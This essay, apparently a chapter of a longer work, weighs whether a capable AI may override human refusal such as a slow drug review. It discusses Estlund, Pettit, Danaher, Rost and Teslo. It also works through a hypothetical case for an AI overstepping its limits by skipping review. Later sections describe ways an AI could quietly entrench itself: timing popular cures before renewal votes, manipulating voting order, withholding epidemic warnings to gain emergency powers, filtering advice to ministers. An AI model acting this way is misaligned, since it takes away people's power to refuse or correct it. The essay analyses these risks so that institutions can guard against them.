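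Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an AI secretly serves one person, and they then watch it behave perfectly for a year. A benevolent AI would certainly behave this way. If a disloyal AI would also do so nine times out of ten, because it is waiting for a better moment, the chance that it is disloyal falls only to about 9%. But passing a test that a benevolent AI would always pass, and a disloyal AI would pass only one time in ten, would reduce the chance to about 1%. People might therefore learn more from a good audit of the training data than from watching the AI cure diseases for a year.

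Whether a 1% risk is acceptable depends on what the AI wants to bypass. Suppose that waiting for approval would reduce welfare by 1 unit and permanent rule by the wrong people would reduce it by 100. Bypassing approval is then worthwhile only if the chance of such rule is below about 1%. If waiting would reduce welfare by 20 units, as it might for a vaccine that would save hundreds of thousands of children, the threshold rises to about 17%. Nobody can measure these quantities well. But most delays to a vaccine cause deaths without protecting anyone from permanent rule, so people may be able to remove some sources of delay and keep others.

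### Faster decisions that can still be refusals

The ethics committees and regulators in the COPCOV trial took a median of 104 days to give a country's initial decision. They could have decided in ten days and still had the power to refuse. Countries could also run ethics and regulatory reviews at the same time without giving up either. These changes would help a benevolent AI far more than a would-be dictator, who would gain very little from them. Dropping the requirement that several officials approve orders to military robots would be much riskier, because that requirement exists to let them refuse. A sensible principle is to speed up decisions that people can later reverse, and to be far more careful with decisions that give someone power over the people who would reverse them.

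This principle would not settle every case. Sometimes waiting protects people, as when evidence about thalidomide emerged during Kelsey's review. And some tools serve both purposes. To find every child who had missed a fourth dose of malaria vaccine, an AI might need to know where each family lived and when the parents were at home. A government could use the same records to find its opponents. The health ministry could keep the records from the police only if its officials could refuse a request from the president.

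A pandemic greatly strengthens the case for faster decisions, but Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders also face less scrutiny in a crisis and may use emergency powers to introduce AI that obeys them. A law could let regulators move faster for a fixed period and require parliament to vote on any extension. It could also exclude changes to who controls soldiers, police, courts or elections. Such a law would do little to hinder a benevolent AI in delivering vaccines, though the AI would have to wait for the vote on any extension.

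AI could also speed up the checks by helping regulators, courts and legislators read applications and look for hidden risks, as long as the applicant did not control that AI. People would still need to decide which checks to shorten, because an AI under review could remove the ones most likely to stop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that slow institutions need improving before AI progress accelerates, because afterwards there will be too little time for long debate and trial and error. A parliament that wants quick vaccine approvals and strict control of military AI therefore has good reason to write both sets of rules now.

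## Whether good results are enough to justify overriding refusal

Even a parliament with good rules will sometimes delay or refuse something that would save lives. A benevolent AI, by definition, accepts such decisions, but we can still ask whether it should. If consent matters only because refusals expose mistakes, an AI that made no mistakes could do without it. But people's agreement may also be part of what makes some outcomes good. A perfect matchmaker might know whom you should marry, but even if the marriage turned out happy, a wedding she forced on you would lack something.

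### Two hundred days of review

Suppose an AI has a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a day, and the law requires a 200-day review before it can be used. If the treatment works, 200,000 people who could have been saved will die during the review. Someone who judges decisions by their results will say that the review has victims just as a bad drug does, and that its victims are easier to ignore only because nobody knows who they are.

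The treatment might also be harmful. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong about it, and H the number of people it would then kill before anyone stopped it. If the review would catch every harmful treatment, skipping it saves lives on average when

(1 − p) × 200,000 > p × H

| Deaths if the AI is wrong (H) | Skipping the review saves lives on average if p is below |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 91% |
| 200,000 | 50% |
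| 2 million | 9% |
| 20 million | 1% |

A pill that doctors could withdraw after the first bad reports belongs near the top of the table. Nobody could recall a gene drive, so it might belong at the bottom or not in the table at all.

The review might also reject a good treatment. If it had a 5% chance of doing so, and the rejection stood for ten years, the expected deaths from waiting would rise from 200,000 to about 370,000, which strengthens the case for overriding. But the AI estimates p itself, and it could be wrong about that too. Suppose it calculates a 0.1% chance of harm, but there is a 2% chance of a hidden flaw in its judgement that would make half its treatments harmful. The real chance of harm is then about 1.1%, which reverses the conclusion in the last row.

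The table also includes only one alternative, the full 200-day review. An equally thorough 20-day review would save 180,000 of the 200,000 lives and keep the power to refuse. Skipping that review would save only 20,000 more, so with 2 million at risk, p would have to be below 1% instead of 9%. Much of the argument for overriding a slow regulator therefore supports speeding up its review instead.

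### Refusing for oneself and for others

Most of the people who die during the review would have agreed to the treatment. The regulator refuses on their behalf, so respect for consent does not clearly favour the regulator. A patient who refuses for herself is different, because an AI can respect her choice and still treat everyone who wants treatment. With infectious diseases, however, one person's refusal can endanger others, which is partly why vaccination teams in India used force against families who refused the smallpox vaccine.

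The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point about voters in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006). He argued that a panel of economists that blocked a tariff would mainly be stopping the majority from bossing consumers around. He added that if it is arrogant to rule people because you know better, it is even more arrogant to rule them when you don't know better.

This is a good argument against an official who blocks a cure that patients want, but it doesn't justify rule by AI. An AI that governed a country would itself be giving people orders, because it would have to tax them, punish them and decide whose land a power line crosses.

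### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Caplan was debating David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University who accepts that some people know better than others what a country should do. In an early paper, Estlund wrote that such knowledge would give them a claim to power that was important but not conclusive. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*, and asks the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His argument runs roughly as follows:

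1. Some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them.
2. Nobody may force decisions on others without a justification that a wide range of reasonable people could accept.
3. Reasonable people can doubt any particular group's claim to be the experts.
4. So knowing best is not enough to give anyone authority.

In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund applies this to giving economists or college graduates more say. He writes that it doesn't matter whether he doubts their expertise, because some reasonable citizens could. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that legitimate bosses can exist, but they need a better justification than "because I know best".

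The second step is the weakest. Estlund does not require everyone's agreement, because that would let a vicious or irrational person veto any government. He therefore has to say whose objections count. In a 2006 reply in Cato Unbound, Caplan called this test close to a circular defence of democracy. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objection would also be fatal to democracy and every other plausible system. A reasonable person might, after all, doubt that the majority deserves to rule. Expert rule may pass the test if only a few objections count, but no system passes if very many do.

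A superintelligence might also weaken the third step. Citizens can reasonably doubt economists, who often disagree and have a mixed record of forecasts. If an AI had made correct public predictions for 20 years, it might be unreasonable to doubt its grasp of medicine. But that record would not show how much liberty people should give up for an extra year of life, and an AI that ruled would have to decide such questions constantly.

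Two other philosophers reach a similar conclusion while relying less on Estlund's test. Viehoff (2016) argues in *Authority and Expertise* that citizens have reason to obey an expert only if they can identify the expert and follow her instructions more reliably than they could work out the answer themselves. People who disagree about politics will usually pick different experts, so no single expert gains authority over everyone. Citizens would face the same difficulty if rival superintelligences gave conflicting advice.

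In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) argues that Estlund's argument does not rule out every form of expert rule. He points out that how people make a decision can change which options are available. Suppose an AI's vaccination plan protects 95% of those who cooperate and the voters' plan protects 80%. If 60% of people cooperate with a plan imposed on them and 90% with one they voted for, the AI's plan protects 57% of the population and the voters' plan 72%. Here, even someone who cares only about results should want consent. An AI that could make everyone cooperate would avoid this problem, but only by using force or irresistible persuasion.

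### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power even when nobody suffers from it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he gives the example of a slave whose master happens to be kind and never interferes. The slave may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit concludes that being left alone is not enough for freedom, because the slave is still dominated.

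Applied to AI, the argument has three premises. The first is that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power over them, even if that power is never used. The second is that an AI that could override any law would have such power. The third is that this unfreedom is a serious wrong that good treatment does not cancel out. Pettit thinks a state can coerce people through taxes and punishment without dominating them if they share control over it equally.

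Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer attack the first premise, arguing that the probability of interference limits freedom, so a master who would certainly never interfere takes away very little. Pettit's test also seems hard for anyone to pass. Any large group of your neighbours could rob you if they agreed to, yet few people would say the neighbours dominate you.

The argument has a further problem as an objection to overriding in particular. If what matters is the AI's ability to override people, an AI with that ability already dominates them while it waits for the 200-day review, and skipping the review would only reveal this. Pettit's argument therefore works better as a reason not to create an AI that nobody can control than as a rule for what such an AI should do once it exists. An AI that took his view seriously might use its power to help people build checks that it could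 not remove.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher worries about a more ordinary loss of control. He uses *algocracy* to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. For example, a tax authority's software might choose whom to audit when an official asks, issue court summonses unless an official intervenes, or do everything alone. Even in the first case, an official who can't understand why the software chose someone has little basis for disagreeing.

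Danaher assumes that legitimacy depends on both results and how people reach them. Someone who cared only about results might accept cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate, while someone who cared only about fairness of procedure might accept a fair procedure that led to terrible decisions. He argues that governments have good reason to use algorithms because they will often produce better results. But the best algorithms may rely on factors too complex for people to understand, and people who can't follow a decision can't meaningfully take part in it. He considers both resisting the algorithms and accommodating them, and doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

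The weakest step is the inference that a decision is illegitimate because people don't understand it. Surgeons use anaesthetics whose workings nobody fully understands, and few patients think this makes their consent invalid. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights. For instance, a man who can't find out why he was fined can't appeal. If an AI gave him an honest explanation he could follow, and a judge he trusted could cancel the fine, it might not matter that neither he nor the judge could follow all of the AI's reasoning.

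But people can fully understand a decision and still have no part in it. An AI could explain clearly why it had put a well at the north end of a village, and the villagers would still have had no say in where it went. That loss seems small for one well and much larger if the AI decides where they live, what their children learn and whom their country fights. Consent seems most like part of what makes an outcome good when the question is how people want to live together, and least so when an official is checking whether a drug is toxic.

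### Rost's six conditions

Tony Rost runs an organisation that studies how people could govern AI systems far more capable than themselves. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. It tries to do its job, its authority expires unless people renew it, and human institutions may overrule or dissolve it. Rost asks whether even this arrangement could meet six conditions that he draws from political theory and AI safety research:

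| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest and constrain the AI | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The AI does only what lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
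| Resilience | Government still works if the AI fails | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Accountability | The AI must justify its decisions and face penalties | Depends mainly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |

The *subsidiarity* failure happens because the AI succeeds. A legislature sees it do one job well and gives it another, or it exceeds its mandate in a crisis and people approve afterwards because it helped. Each step may be democratic, but local government slowly loses its work. Rost suggests legal limits on the AI's mandate, enforced by independent reviewers. For resilience, he suggests several AIs that check one another, so that no single failure brings down the whole system. Both proposals seem reasonable, but the reviewers would have to keep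 refusing an AI that could show them the benefits lost with each refusal.

Rost observes that the conditions stop working as separate safeguards if nobody can judge a superintelligence's performance. Its overseers then can't evaluate its explanations, decide when to punish it or contest its decisions effectively. These checks would tend to fail together, just as copies of one AI would probably all obey a plotter's order or all refuse it. A central bank, by contrast, may explain itself badly and still answer to legislators who can judge whether it met its inflation target and can replace its governor.

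One objection is that the result follows from how Rost set up the test, since he takes his conditions from democratic theory and applies them to an AI that nobody can understand. He replies that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the conditions can be met. But the two failures that he says need new theory still follow almost directly from assuming that people can neither understand the AI's reasoning nor overrule it in practice.

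The first assumption is too strong for many decisions. Doctors can read the results of a vaccine trial without knowing how the AI designed the vaccine. Rost himself suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. He also describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which fits these areas well. According to Raz, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its instructions do better at what they already have reason to do, and they need only its record to judge this. Rost worries that a superintelligence could shape the measures people use to judge that record.

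### Comfortable and powerless

The writer Ruxandra Teslo once met someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he didn't want this, but that it was much better than everyone dying. In her essay *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), she warns that even the hopeful plans may leave people as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation" that they no longer direct.

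Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully *aligned*, meaning that it had the right aims. She asks how anyone could establish that, and when most of humanity would get to consent. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports her further point that handing over this choice permanently would bind later generations. Even a unanimous vote today would not include people born next year, who might be unable to reverse the decision.

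A poll published later that month suggests that most Americans don't want this. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies describe as successes. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some respondents may have pictured an AI that goes wrong, despite the question's wording, and opinions about something nobody has experienced could change quickly. But an AI that took power now could hardly claim these people's consent.

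Amodei, too, rejected handover in late November. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies have no better plan than handover, though they know people don't want it. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

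Teslo's warning about permanently handing over control is persuasive, but it doesn't settle what people should do about a slow drug review. Someone could want humans to make all major decisions and still be furious that a committee took 200 days to make this one.

### Agreements with an AI that can predict the answer

Several arrangements would let people use a superintelligence's abilities while keeping the power to refuse. Each becomes less reliable if the AI can predict what people will agree to. Politicians drop plans they expect voters to reject, which is partly how voters control them, so prediction is not harmful in itself. The problem arises when the AI changes what voters want so that they will accept the plan.

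**Revocable delegation** gives the AI a job that people can take back. A country might let it run hospital supplies for five years, much as legislatures let central banks set interest rates. The AI could make itself hard to dismiss without breaking any rule. It might announce a popular cure the week before the vote on its contract, or do the work so well that after 20 years no human knew how to do it. If 54% of voters wanted to end the arrangement and the AI honestly persuaded one in ten of them to change their minds, the arrangement would survive with just over 51% of the vote. Countries could keep revocation a real option by letting the AI's authority lapse unless voters renewed it, and by having human staff run the system for a few weeks each year.

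**Consent to a procedure** means that people agree in advance how to decide and then accept the result. Parliament might rule, for example, that any vaccine that passes three specified trials goes ahead automatically. This could remove much of the delay in the 200-day example without overriding anyone. But an AI that knows how everyone will vote can choose a procedure for the result it produces. Imagine a parliament with three equal parties that must choose how to spend a grant:

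- One prefers clinics to roads, and roads to schools.
- Another prefers roads to schools, and schools to clinics.
- The last prefers schools to clinics, and clinics to roads.

In separate votes, clinics beat roads, roads beat schools, and schools beat clinics, each by two parties to one. If parliament first chooses between roads and schools and then compares the winner with clinics, clinics win. If it starts with clinics and roads, schools win, and if it starts with schools and clinics, roads win. An AI that set the order of votes could therefore get any of the three without lying. Parliament could avoid this by drawing the order by lot or fixing it before anyone knew what the options would be.

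**Overriding only in emergencies** would limit how often the AI could act without permission. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months to deal with a crisis. According to Rost, Cincinnatus dealt with his in 16 days in 458 BC and immediately resigned, though modern emergency powers have tended to last and spread. An emergency is hard to define by the number of deaths. Malaria alone kills about 1,670 people a day, so if 1,000 deaths a day justified overriding the law, the AI could always override it to fight malaria. An AI that wanted emergency powers could foresee an epidemic and say nothing until it was too late for ordinary measures. Someone other than the AI would therefore have to declare the emergency, and the AI would need a strict duty to warn.

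**Advice without command** leaves every decision with people. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer program's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, but not to let it determine the sentence. Rost thinks this division works when judges can still form their own view, but doubts it would work if the adviser were far more capable than the person deciding. A superintelligent adviser could predict which wording a minister would accept and offer her only that. If she then approved 1,000 recommendations in a row, nobody could tell from the record whether the advice was always good or she had stopped judging it. Airport staff who screen luggage almost never see a weapon, so some airports test them by adding images of fake weapons to the scans. A government could similarly have an independent team add a few bad recommendations to the AI's real ones. If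 the minister approved those too, her power to refuse would be only a formality.
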